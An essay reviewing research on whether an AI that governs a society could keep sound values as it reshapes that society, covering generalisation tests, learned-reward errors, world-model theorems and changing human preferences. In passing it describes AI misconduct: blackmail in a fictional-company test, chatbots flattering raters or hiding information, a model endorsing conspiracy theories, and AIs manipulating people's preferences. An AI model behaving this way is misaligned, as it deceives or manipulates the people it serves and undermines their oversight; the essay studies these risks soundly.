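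This result may fit with the others. OpenAI's documents were mostly about fictional AIs in particular situations and did not explain the model's own principles. OpenAI also left out the usual safety training afterwards to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues found that documents and examples together had a much larger effect than either alone. Reading about good behaviour may help a model learn from later examples but do little without them.

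Developers can also give a model new principles after its training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train models to reason from unfamiliar principles that a user supplies with the task. These models followed new principles better than models that simply received them as instructions, including in finance and medicine, which the training had left out. With a method like this, an automated town could give its AI a new principle about unpaid work without retraining it. People would still have to notice that the old principle had stopped working and agree on a new one.

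### Two readings of the evidence

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith finds real but limited encouragement in the good behaviour of current models. He argues that this behaviour carries over fairly well from the training examples to at least somewhat unfamiliar inputs. He complains that people who worry about AI often count strange failures as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the lack of more failures as evidence that it is easier.

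He still calls casual comfort premature and finds it plausible that current models have rather alien motivations underneath. But he points out that image classifiers also work in ways unlike human vision, and they can still be reliable enough for practical use on pictures they were not trained on. Like his other reassurances, this one is mainly about AIs that follow instructions.

Carlsmith expects two well-known pessimists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to reply that the generalisation people care about most is "importantly different". For a governing AI, critics can argue more specifically that good behaviour on an unfamiliar prompt about a familiar society doesn't show that a model's values would hold up in an unfamiliar society. The fictional company in Anthropic's tests was new to the model, but it had bosses, engineers, affairs and email. Nearly everybody agrees that blackmail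 is wrong in such a company, so the model had to apply an answer that people already had.

Researchers also have a practical reason to prefer such cases. A test usually needs an answer key, so they tend to leave out questions on which people have no settled view. A governing AI that changed society would face more of those questions. Zhang and colleagues used no answer key for their main comparison, and the models disagreed a lot. The requests in the study still came from present society, so the result is only weak evidence of what would happen in a new one.

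Every experiment so far has taken place in existing society, so if critics could dismiss a result for that reason alone, no good behaviour by any model could ever count in its favour. It is also unclear how unfamiliar a future society would be to a language model, since these models are trained on accounts of feudal villages, monasteries and kibbutzim, as well as a great deal of science fiction. Some changes that would puzzle a resident of the automated town might resemble something in the model's training text.

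Carlsmith seems right that the results should raise confidence somewhat. Before the experiments with advice and health conversations, good behaviour could easily have turned out to be limited to the subjects and formats of training, but it extended beyond them. However, small changes, such as adding tools to a chat, caused the failures, and developers fixed them only after someone had tested for them and knew what the right behaviour was. That process would help much less with a change that takes thirty years and leaves people unsure what they want.

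### An experiment to separate them

A suitable experiment would keep the AI the same while the society around it changed enough to separate things that some of its concepts group together. *Emergence World* could provide much of the setup. Akkil and colleagues say their platform can stage events the agents cannot anticipate, such as sudden scarcity or infrastructure failure. Scarcity alone would not be enough, because everybody already knows that starvation is bad. The simulated town would need a change like automation, which separates output from effort.

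Researchers could let one AI govern a simulated town for several simulated decades. They would freeze the model, so that its values could not drift, and tell it the true consequences of each option, so that it could not fail because of bad forecasts. At the start and at intervals afterwards, they would give it cases to decide. A panel of people who had studied the town's history would decide the same cases without seeing the AI's answers. The researchers would then count how often the AI disagreed with a clear majority of the panel.

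The comparison that matters is between strange cases from the original town and ordinary cases from the changed one. The first kind would test the AI on unfamiliar prompts and the second on an unfamiliar society. With invented figures, the two readings might predict something like this:

| Cases | AI against the panel, if Carlsmith's reading is right | AI against the panel, if the critics are right |
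|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases, original town | 5% | 5% |
| Strange cases, original town | 8% | 8% |
| Ordinary cases, changed town | 9% | 35% |

To test whether it matters who causes the change, the researchers could add a second town and make changes of about the same size there themselves, without regard to what the AI prefers. If the AI did worse in the town it had shaped than in the second, that would support the suspicion that a ruler with flawed standards steers society towards the cases where those standards fail.

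The experiment would share some faults with the simulated economies. Language models would probably play the residents, and they might accept changes that real people would resist. Counting only cases with a clear majority would also exclude those that divided the panel, which may be the most important. A bad result would still be strong evidence for the critics, since a real society could change in many more ways than a simulated one. A good result would be weaker evidence, but it would be the first to show a model's values working in a society that the model had changed.

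## Can the values be checked before society has changed?

Testers can check a governing AI's values on cases from the present society or on simulated cases from a future one. Present cases are real, but they leave out the conditions the AI will create.

Suppose testers draw 3,000 cases at random from the present society and the AI decides all of them acceptably. They can then be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 such cases. But suppose it always fails on one kind of case, which makes up one in 100,000 cases today. The sample had only a 3% chance of including one. If the AI's reforms make this kind half of all cases, it will fail half the time, even though the testers' conclusion about the old society is still true.

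A sample of 300,000 would probably have caught this fault. But no sample, however large, can include a kind of case that doesn't exist yet. Reweighting old data to resemble a new population, as statisticians often do, doesn't help either, because the old data has no cases of that kind to reweight.

Testers can also invent cases, as researchers did in most of the experiments on current models. A failure on an invented case is useful evidence and may be found with little effort, but passing is less informative because the cases cover only the distinctions that somebody thought of.

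### Simulating the new society

A simulation could produce the missing cases, but the test would depend on the simulation's world model and on whoever scores the outcomes. In the story about elderly care, the simulation would have to predict that families almost stop visiting. Somebody would then have to decide whether contentment without family is good. If people living today decide, they will be judging a description, and whoever writes it chooses what to mention. If simulated residents decide, their approval is one more prediction by the world model.

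*Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) measured an example of the first difficulty in genetic engineering. It compared simulators that predict how well a genetic circuit will work in a cell. A simpler simulator chose the best design from each of 72 sets, and a more detailed one scored those choices. On average, the choices fell short of the best available design by 37% of the range between best and worst. In one yeast library, the shortfall was only 11% for signal quality but 80% for the burden on the cell's growth, because the simpler simulator didn't represent that burden.

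More searching often made the results worse. When language models proposed designs and received scores from the less detailed simulator, the shortfall grew from 60% to 74% over five rounds. The stronger of two models more often found the design that this simulator scored highest, but its results were slightly worse on the detailed simulator. More searching helped in a comparison where both simulators scored the same design highest.

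Flynn also found a fairly effective remedy: using about a third of the available computation to rescore the simpler simulator's top designs with the detailed one. This reduced the average excess shortfall from 0.305 to 0.016, although Flynn chose that fraction using the same data. An AI government could check its leading plans the same way if it had a better model of society. But Flynn's detailed simulator used laboratory measurements of individual genetic parts, and nobody can take such measurements of institutions that don't exist.

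### Low error and large losses

Developers often train an AI to score outcomes using examples that people have rated. The learned scores can be nearly right on average and still lead the AI to make a terrible choice.

For example, suppose an AI learns to score care arrangements from 1,000 past cases. It scores family care and care homes exactly right, but only one case involved all-machine care, and that resident happened to give a very positive report.

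| Arrangement | Past cases | True value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family care | 600 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Care home | 399 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All-machine care | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average error is 0.001, which would look excellent in a test. But the AI chooses the arrangement with the highest score, so it puts everyone in all-machine care, which results in a loss of 0.6, the largest possible. If all-machine care had been one case in a million, the average error would have been a thousand times smaller, but the loss would have been the same.

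Good coverage prevents this. If each arrangement had made up at least a tenth of the cases, an average error of 0.001 could have caused a loss of at most 0.01, because a large error on any arrangement would have raised the average.

Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove general versions of both points in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given set of conditions, a low enough error in the learned reward guarantees a small loss. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a learned reward can be that accurate and still produce a policy with a large loss. They show that this problem can persist even when training penalises the AI for departing from its original behaviour.

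Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, derive bounds in which poor data coverage magnifies the effect of errors in the learned scores. An error that adds the same amount to every option's score in a given situation does no harm, because the same option still wins. In the table, the harm comes from a large error on one option that the data barely covered.

An AI that compares more plans is more likely to find such an error. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a result that the loss from picking the highest-scoring of *n* options can grow with the square root of *n*, so an AI that compared 100 times as many plans could lose ten times as much.

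The same pattern appears in real training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained to answer medical questions using scores based on lists of criteria. At first, its true performance on a separate, unfamiliar test improved along with its training score. The true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

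However, a scoring error does harm only if the AI acts on it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient, a common training method that gradually makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They proved that wrong scores for very unlikely outputs have little effect over a limited period of training. A learner that almost never tried all-machine care might never discover that such care had an inflated score. Some errors even help, because a low score for a mediocre output can stop the learner from settling for it. The proofs use a simplified model, but experiments with language models supported the idea that some errors matter much more than others. These results are less reassuring about an AI that lists its possible plans and compares their scores, because it would consider even plans that had been very rare.

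### A theorem about AI government

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) make the most direct attempt to say when an AI could govern safely, in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* In their slides on the paper, they say that governments, in theory, predict how each course of action would affect society and then choose the one that maximises social welfare. They want evidence before the AI takes power, because a single bad action could outweigh all the benefits.

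They start by giving each person a utility, a number that shows how satisfied that person would be in a given state of society. A formula combines these numbers into social welfare, W. It can be the average, or it can give more weight to people who are worse off. The value of a policy π, starting from state s, is

V(π, s) = E[W(s₁) + γW(s₂) + γ²W(s₃) + …].

E means the expected value, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later welfare count for less. By their definition, an AI is aligned if it always takes the actions that maximise this sum.

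Perfect maximisation is too much to ask for, so they look for a policy that is "probably approximately aligned". From any state, such a policy must come within a tolerance ε of the best possible value, with at least a chosen probability. They prove that a computer could find one if its world model satisfies

D(p, p̂) < ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8R²)

for every state and every action. Here p gives the real probabilities of what happens next, p̂ gives the model's, and R is the range of welfare in one period. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when they are identical.

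Suppose welfare varies between 0 and 1 each year and γ is 0.95. Total welfare can then be at most 20, so a tolerance of 1 is 5% of the maximum. The permitted divergence is 0.05⁶/8, or about 2 in a billion.

For an event with a real probability of 50%, the model would have to predict a probability between about 49.997% and 50.003%. To estimate a probability that precisely from experience, a government would need to take the same action in the same situation about 250 million times. And the condition covers every state and action, including actions that nobody has ever taken and states that arise only after decades of the AI's rule.

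The proof describes a policy that would work. For each possible action, the AI draws many possible next states from its world model and asks a sample of people to rate them. It repeats this from each simulated state, far into the future, and takes the action with the best estimated total rating. With the numbers above, ten possible actions and the proof's settings, the AI would look about 160 steps ahead and draw about 14 trillion simulated states for each action it considers, even with a perfect world model. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that the policy is resource-intensive and doubt that anyone could use it as a primary tool for social decisions.

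The method also relies on people being able to rate a complete description of a future society. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list this as a limitation.

Their assumption about the population matters even more here. They assume the same people live in the society throughout and each person's utilities never change, because the best interests of society become "ill-defined" if they do. Taken literally, this means nobody is born, dies or comes to want something different. They say it is unclear how to model evolving preferences, let alone include them in the analysis. A governing AI that changed schools and family life would probably break this assumption, and the theorem would then not apply even if the AI's world model were perfect.

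### Policies that avoid ruin

Berdoz and Wattenhofer also propose a weaker standard, which only requires an AI to avoid destructive actions. They call a policy safe if, with high probability, each action it might take leads to states from which some policy could still achieve at least a minimum level of future welfare, ω. This rules out a measure that pleases everyone this year but leaves society with no good options.

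The method can make any AI safe in this sense, even one whose workings nobody understands. A separate program estimates the value of each action and blocks those below a threshold, and the AI chooses among the rest. The threshold includes a margin for errors in the world model and for the limited number of simulated futures and people rating them.

Suppose ω is 10, half the maximum total in the earlier example. With a perfect model and unlimited samples, an action passes if its estimated value is at least 10.5. If the model can be wrong by 0.1 percentage points about a 50% event, the threshold rises to 11.3. If it can be wrong by one percentage point, the threshold is 18.5 out of a possible 20, and at about 1.2 points no action can pass. Berdoz and Wattenhofer note that an inaccurate model would make the AI refuse to act. Their guarantee is that a stopped AI has probably not left society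 in a destructive state, but stopping can itself do harm, for example if the government no longer pays pensions.

The definition also averages over what might happen next, so it could count an action with a 20% chance of total ruin as safe if the other outcomes were good enough. And it counts a state as recoverable if an ideal policy could rescue society from it, even if nobody knows what that policy is.

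### When a world model ranks policies the wrong way round

A world model can predict well and still mislead an AI about which of two policies is better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true.

For example, a world model predicts that an extra million for schools would add 3 units of welfare and an extra million for hospitals would add 2. The real gains would be 2 for schools and 3 for hospitals. The model correctly predicts that more money for either would help. But if the AI moves a million from hospitals to schools, welfare falls by one unit instead of rising by one as predicted.

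The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when an AI can adjust its policy continuously. If one model scores a small adjustment as an improvement and another scores it as a change for the worse, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If there is no such adjustment, the two models must rank all policies identically, unless one of them scores every policy the same. The result still holds if the AI considers only policies that are close to the best. With a finite list of policies, reversals are not inevitable, but nobody has found a general condition that rules them out.

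Many reversals will be trivial. If the gains in the example had been 2.51 and 2.49, and the model had swapped them, the AI would have lost only 0.02. The paper therefore asks when a model can avoid serious reversals, in which it prefers the worse policy by more than ε and that policy really is worse by more than ε. The answer depends on how far ahead the AI plans. Its effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 years when γ is 0.95. Serious reversals are impossible as long as this is no longer than the "safe horizon",

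H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2,

where rewards lie between 0 and 1 each period, and δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place for any state and action.

For a tolerance of 1 and a horizon of 20 years, δ can be at most 0.28%. Within the safe horizon, the model's estimate for any policy is wrong by at most ε. The policy it rates highest is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one, or a tenth of the maximum in this example.

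In the next table, the tolerance is always 5% of the maximum total welfare. The second column shows how much a year's welfare counts if it comes 80 years from now, about the time spruce takes to mature.

| Discount factor | Weight of welfare in 80 years | Divergence allowed by Berdoz and Wattenhofer | Misplaced probability allowed within the safe horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.02% | 31 in a billion | 0.58% |
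| 0.95 | 1.7% | 2 in a billion | 0.28% |
| 0.99 | 45% | 0.003 in a billion | 0.05% |

The conditions are easier to meet for AIs that care little about the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.95, an AI would almost ignore the decline of the spruce forests. With 0.99, it would take the decline seriously but would need a much more accurate model of the next century.

Current models of society are far less accurate than this. Mi and colleagues' simulated economy, for example, was off by 17 percentage points on the share of people who would work no hours.

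### Does failing these conditions prove that an AI would govern badly?

A world model that meets Berdoz and Wattenhofer's condition guarantees a nearly optimal policy, but a model that falls short doesn't necessarily lead to a bad one. The safe horizon shows that the tolerable error can be much larger. If an AI could plan perfectly in a society with a finite number of possible states, its loss would stay within 1 even with an error of 0.12 percentage points in any probability, which is nearly 40 times the error the condition allows for a 50% event.

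Both conditions also depend on the worst case across all states and actions. An AI might have a very inaccurate model of what would happen if it abolished money, but this would do no harm if it never considered doing so. Real errors may also partly cancel out, whereas a worst-case bound is calculated as if they were all in the same direction.

This reply is strong against anyone who treats the theorems as proof that AI government must fail, but it is weaker as a reason for confidence, because an AI that searches for the best plan tends to favour plans it overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about learned rewards, which need to be reliable in the areas where optimisation leads. For example, an AI that overestimated how good life without money would be would have a reason to consider it.

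*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects to measuring loss against the best possible outcome. Suppose an ideal government would achieve a value of 100, society without the AI would achieve 60, and the AI achieves 70. The AI falls 30 short of the ideal, but people are better off with it than without it.

They propose two other reference points. The first is the value of what would happen without the AI, and the second is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The second is usually far lower, because so much of the present world is the result of people improving it. They measure a catastrophe by how far the AI takes society from the first towards the second. If the second were 10 in this example, an AI that achieved 35 would have taken society halfway.

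This seems a better measure for deciding whether to accept an AI government, since nobody has an ideal one to compare it with. It would also make the theorems less worrying, because an AI could miss their tolerances by a wide margin and still do some good. But testers would have to estimate how society would develop without the AI and know how people value states of society that nobody has lived in.

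### What assurance is still possible?

A guarantee can be useful even if it depends on assumptions. Großmann discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal in which a verifier uses a world model to check an AI's behaviour against a written safety specification. Großmann objects that an accurate world model is a lot to assume in an open and changing environment. That is a serious problem for an AI that runs a whole society, but much less so for one that only sets parking charges.

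Engineers can also monitor when such a guarantee stops applying. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) describes a program that compares a model's predictions with events as they happen and keeps a running statistical estimate of the model's accuracy. The program needs no assumptions about the environment, and engineers can give more weight to critical predictions. It could warn a government that the AI's world model no longer fits society, but it would not detect an AI that correctly predicted the end of family visits and approved of it.

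Repeated testing could cover the values too. If a reform changes no more than 5% of the cases an AI has to judge, a failure rate of 0.1% before the reform can rise to at most 5.1% afterwards. Testers could then draw a new sample from the changed society, correct any faults, and allow the next reform. Großmann likewise favours continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society over certifying a system once.

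Retesting the AI's values on a new sample of cases after each reform is probably the most practical form of assurance, since it replaces one impossible test with a series of possible ones. It works best for reforms that show their effects quickly and can be reversed. A new way of raising children might change few cases in its first year and most of them a generation later, when the old schools have closed and the reform is hard to undo. The people who score each new sample will also have lived through the previous reforms, and they may approve of results that the original testers would have rejected.

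## Who can judge the results if people's values have changed too?

The people who live in a society that an AI has changed are the obvious ones to judge it, because they know the new conditions firsthand, while the original testers could only imagine them. But the AI's rule will also have shaped what they want, know and find normal.

A man who was 50 when machines replaced family care can remember both. His granddaughter, who enters care sixty years later, has never seen a relative care for an aging parent. If she says she is content with machine care, she is probably telling the truth, but she has no family care to compare it with. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that people's preferences never change.

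### Which values should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it for fast food. The assistant could hold her to the first request or respect the second. It could also soothe her worries about her health until she no longer minded. She would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that might once have horrified her.

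Carroll and colleagues study such cases by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes a series of decisions. In the usual version, the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and one fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written *c* here, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates results, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model then has two parts:

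- T(s′, c′ | s, c, a) gives the probability of each new state of the world and each new state of mind.
- R_c(s, a, s′) scores the result as a person in state of mind *c* would.

An action can therefore change how people will score later actions. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy scores best under every state of mind the person could reach. In that case, someone has to decide which state of mind to use for the scoring.

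Their examples concern one person, but they think the model could easily represent the combined preferences of a society. Suppose a governing AI is deciding whether to replace family care with machines for the next ten years. Residents originally score each year of family care 6 and each year of machine care 3. After two years with machines, they would find family care intrusive and score it 4, and they would score machine care 8. Without machines, their values would stay the same.

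Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. In this example, they give the following totals:

| Standard | Values that score each year | Family care | Machine care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier values | Residents' values at the start | 60 | 30 |
| Values at each moment | Residents' values in that year | 60 | 70 |
| Later values | Residents' values at the end | 60 | 80 |
| Values without the AI | Values residents would have had anyway | 60 | 30 |
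| Values at each moment, without influence | Residents' values in that year | 60 | Ruled out |
| One year at a time | This year's values, ignoring the future | 6 | 3 |
| Idealised values | Values that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unanimity | Every set of values residents could reach | Allowed | Ruled out |

People favour keeping family care before their values change and replacing it afterwards. Even if the AI predicts everything correctly, it cannot determine which choice is better until someone picks a standard for judging them.

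Carroll and colleagues find a fault in each of them. Relying on earlier values can preserve people's mistakes. In one of their examples, an AI learns Bob's values when he is already a conspiracy theorist and wants more conspiracy content. The AI would keep supplying it, and if Bob somehow lost interest, it would draw him back in. Asking him again might not help, because he would probably repeat the request. Earlier values can also make people miserable. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that served this ambition would encourage him to become a poet, and would continue even after he had come to hate the life.

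Judging each year by the values people hold at the time rewards an AI for making people easier to please, even though it seems fair to let those who live through a year score it. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting where people can move from one state of mind to another but not return, this standard favours changing people if they would give higher average scores afterwards and the AI plans far enough ahead. The care example follows the same pattern, with family care scoring higher over four years (24 to 22) and machine care scoring higher over six (38 to 36). Making the AI plan only for the short term is not a reliable fix, because some harmful influence raises scores immediately. Clickbait, for instance, attracts a reader today and destroys trust later.

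Judging results by people's later values has the advantage of hindsight, but it gives an AI even more freedom to change people, because their earlier objections don't count. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot trained this way can earn a good rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

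Idealised values are what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. These idealised people don't exist, so nobody can ask them what they want. An AI could try to infer their values from ordinary behaviour, but it would have to separate what people want from the mistakes they make, and in general it can't do that from behaviour alone. Somebody would also have to choose among the possible idealisations. Even if they chose well, acting on the chosen values could lead people to abandon them, as happened with Derek.

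Carroll and colleagues propose the unanimity standard, which permits a policy only if every set of values that people could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always meets this standard, so a system following it would probably often do nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that the standard may be too restrictive, but suggest that if no action is clearly good, people should consider whether to build the system at all.

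We can't tell from the figures which standard is right. Suppose they described two years of hard schooling, which children dislike at first and are glad of later. Many people would then side with the later values, although the totals would be the same. Carroll and colleagues make this point in general terms, and they doubt that there is a definitive standard. They remain cautiously optimistic because people usually manage to help one another in acceptable ways without one.

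### Performative target shift

In performative target shift, an AI changes both the cases it meets and the values by which people judge its results. Großmann notes that norms about gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have changed a great deal within decades, so these values would change even without an AI's influence, and a governing AI would change them further.

In the care example, residents who have family care prefer it by 6 to 3, and residents who are used to machines prefer machines by 8 to 4. Each society would vote to keep what it has, so a vote before the reform and another ten years later would give opposite results, even if nobody had lied to the voters. Approval after the reform is therefore weak evidence that the reform was good. Disapproval would be more informative, because it would show that residents had not gotten used to the machines.

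Some evidence from current AI systems suggests that people's approval is a poor guide to whether a system is influencing them badly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received more approval than average.

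Sharma and colleagues also found a small number of users who had been harmed. In about 50 cases, users adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and often acted on them. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. In about 50 other cases, users sent messages that Claude had written for them, and many regretted it at once because the words didn't sound like their own. People seem to find it harder to regret a belief they now hold than a message that feels foreign to them.

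The study gives only limited support to the worry about values. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of Claude distorting a user's value judgements, although their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation. The higher ratings could also reflect users' genuine wish to let someone else decide. These users could still talk to friends, read newspapers or close the program, which would be harder if an AI governed them.

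### Human judgement outside its own experience

People might misjudge a new society even if the AI left their values alone. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in December 2018, in posts under LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* tag, that human moral judgement has the same weakness as a machine learning system. It developed in a limited range of situations and may give nearly random answers outside them. If so, an AI that checks its plans against human approval relies on judgement that, like the AI's own values, nobody has tested in the new conditions.

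Dai gives the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off. It might matter whether the player saves the game first, whether anyone intends to resume it, and whether identical creatures are living in another copy. People's intuitions about killing come from a world in which death is permanent and nobody has a duplicate. Leaving the game on forever might also be wrong, because the computer could be doing something more valuable.

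An AI could exploit this weakness without meaning to. Dai suggests that it might give people power faster than they could develop morally, or offer them pleasures they couldn't resist. It might also find a bad argument that is extremely persuasive. An AI that tried a million descriptions of a reform to find the one people liked best could easily settle on one that worked because of a flaw in their judgement.

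People have some protection against this. They can notice that a case is strange, distrust their first reaction and think it through. Careful reasoning has worked in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and he points out that neither stopped people from supporting Nazism or joining cults.

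A more basic objection is that people's values can't be mistaken, because there is nothing else to measure them against. This may be true of what people would conclude after long thought, but their first reactions can still be mistaken. Many people reject their own earlier moral judgements after learning more or talking to someone who disagrees. In practice, they may not have time to learn more, or anyone who disagrees to talk to, before the AI acts on their answer.

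Dai suggested that an AI could ultimately answer to idealised people who deliberate in a safe and familiar setting. Such judges would be harder for the AI to influence, but they would know less than the residents about living with the machines.

### Asking people what counts as manipulation

If approval is worth less when an AI has manipulated people, the AI needs to know what manipulation is. Carlsmith thinks people understand this poorly. Brainwashing clearly counts, but emotional rhetoric is a much less clear case. He expects very capable AIs to face doubtful cases constantly, because they will predict people's reactions far better than parents can predict a child's or advertisers a customer's. He also thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people.

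Suppose an AI plans a campaign for machine care and asks residents whether the campaign would be manipulative. It predicts that 70% will accept the campaign if the question describes it as "telling each family about the benefits that matter most to them", but only 30% will if the question describes it as "using each family's worries to change their minds". Both descriptions are accurate. To choose between them fairly, the AI would need to know which wording is manipulative, but that is the kind of question it wanted residents to answer.

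Showing residents both descriptions would help a little, but the AI could also predict the effect of putting either one first. Human pollsters have a milder version of this problem, because they influence answers without knowing exactly how. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. The order of survey questions also affects the answers, and people who choose between two options often value the chosen one more afterwards. An AI that can foresee the result of every wording is in effect choosing the answer when it chooses the wording, even if it isn't trying to.

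Someone other than the AI could write the question, which would help as long as the AI didn't choose the writer or control what the writer knew about the campaign. People would still disagree about the wording, but the AI would no longer be deciding the outcome. So Carlsmith's case is strongest against an AI that writes the question itself or influences everyone else who might write it.

Manipulation may also be easier to learn than defence against it. Dai notes that a manipulator can measure success by checking whether people have adopted the intended values. Nobody has an equally simple way to check whether a change of mind came from manipulation or from useful information.

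### When is a change of values legitimate?

People's values have always changed with their circumstances, and few people think every change is corruption. Kanwal and Tran cite surveys that link generational differences in values to economic security and stable institutions. They also note that societies deliberately shape preferences, for example when schools teach tolerance or health campaigns discourage smoking. Some changes are moral progress. If a governing AI had taken over in 1850 and protected the values of the time, it would have obstructed votes for women.

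The essay series *The Value Change Problem* therefore argues that AI should not cause illegitimate changes in values or prevent legitimate ones. It proposes judging a change mainly by how it happened, including how far people directed the process and whether they could have slowed or stopped it. By this test, a resident's values change legitimately if she tries a care machine for a month, keeps seeing her family and then decides to keep the machine. Another resident may come to like the machine just as much because the AI has closed every other kind of care. The legitimacy of her change is much more doubtful, although both women would give the same answer in a survey.

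Engineers also need to know why people's answers changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that giving some answers more weight than others may suit a considered change of mind, while random variation calls for methods that tolerate noise.

Several papers propose conditions for a fair process. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more an AI can shape preferences, the more its defenders need evidence beyond what people choose. The defenders should be able to show that people endorse the results on reflection and can contest or reverse them, and should have measures of well-being that don't depend on the AI. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that people need recognised procedures for challenging important decisions, even when the AI is technically right. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) recommends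 that AI systems help people examine their views through Socratic inquiry rather than rhetoric, which aims to convince them of something already decided.

Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on an AI's influence. The AI should avoid setting people's immediate wants against their deeper commitments, leave them satisfied in hindsight, keep changes in their preferences within set limits on size and speed, avoid adding to their factual errors, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. The hindsight test has the same weakness as judging by later values, since residents who were used to machines would readily approve of the care reform. The limit on factual errors is more reliable. If residents came to believe that old people had always hated family visits, historians could show that they were wrong, whatever the residents now preferred. But residents could know all the facts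 and still prefer the machines.

Großmann replies to such proposals that a fair process only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining fairness. This is true, but the move may be worth making, because people who disagree about machine care can often agree that nobody should hide the evidence or silence the other side. An AI could still change what they consider fair, though this would probably take longer than changing the kind of care they prefer.

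### What if one system shapes everything?

Most of these conditions need something the AI has not influenced. Kanwal and Tran's limit on the size of a change, for instance, compares people's preferences with what they would have been under some reference policy, such as minimal intervention. *How to prevent "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* points out that as people and AI become more closely connected, it becomes harder to work out what people would have valued without AI. Kanwal and Tran add that minimal intervention is a poor standard where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction.

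Protected dissent can also weaken without censorship. A resident may be free to criticise machine care but be unable to describe what it lacks, because the AI's schools taught her about old age. *AI models inherently alter "human values"* argues that a model can become the most influential voice in a society when institutions lend it their authority and the media repeat its conclusions. People may treat a model's output as science, whereas they could recognise that an emperor was a person who could make mistakes.

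A randomised study of Facebook, which Kanwal and Tran describe, shows how useful it is to have people outside a system's influence. Before the 2018 American election, researchers had some users give up the site. Those users consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The researchers could not have measured these effects by asking only people who were still using Facebook. Nobody could leave an AI government for a few weeks in the same way, because its schools, hospitals and laws would still surround them.

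A government could keep some districts outside the AI's authority and let people move freely between them and the rest of the country. Residents who had lived under both arrangements would be better judges than those who had known only one. Comparing people who had moved in opposite directions would also help, since each group would have got used to a different arrangement first. But the districts would need their own schools, newspapers and budgets, and the AI would have to accept that they might choose arrangements it ranked lower.

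## Could a governing AI notice unfamiliar conditions and act more cautiously?

A governing AI might do less harm if it acted more cautiously once society had moved beyond the conditions in which people tested its values. It would need to detect this change and then choose well.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, the computer scientist Benjamin Plaut imagines a coffee-making robot that was trained on a clear worktop and later finds a vase on it. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. People can't supervise its every action, so he wants the robot to recognise when it is uncertain and ask for help.

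For a governing AI, the equivalent of the vase might be a pension system. Suppose a country pays pensions in proportion to the years people worked. The AI is considering replacing them with equal payments to everyone over 65 from a public fund that owns automated firms.

### Measuring novelty

Engineers can measure how unfamiliar a case is by its distance from the nearest training case. They can also train several models separately and check whether their answers differ, or draw a boundary around the training cases and check whether the new case falls outside it. The simplest method is to check the probability a model assigns to its top answer, since a low probability suggests uncertainty.

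Suppose the AI learned from years in which 55% to 65% of adults had jobs. A year with 54% is one percentage point from the nearest known case, and a year with 10% is 45 points away. An alarm set to go off at a distance of five points would go off only for the year with 10%.

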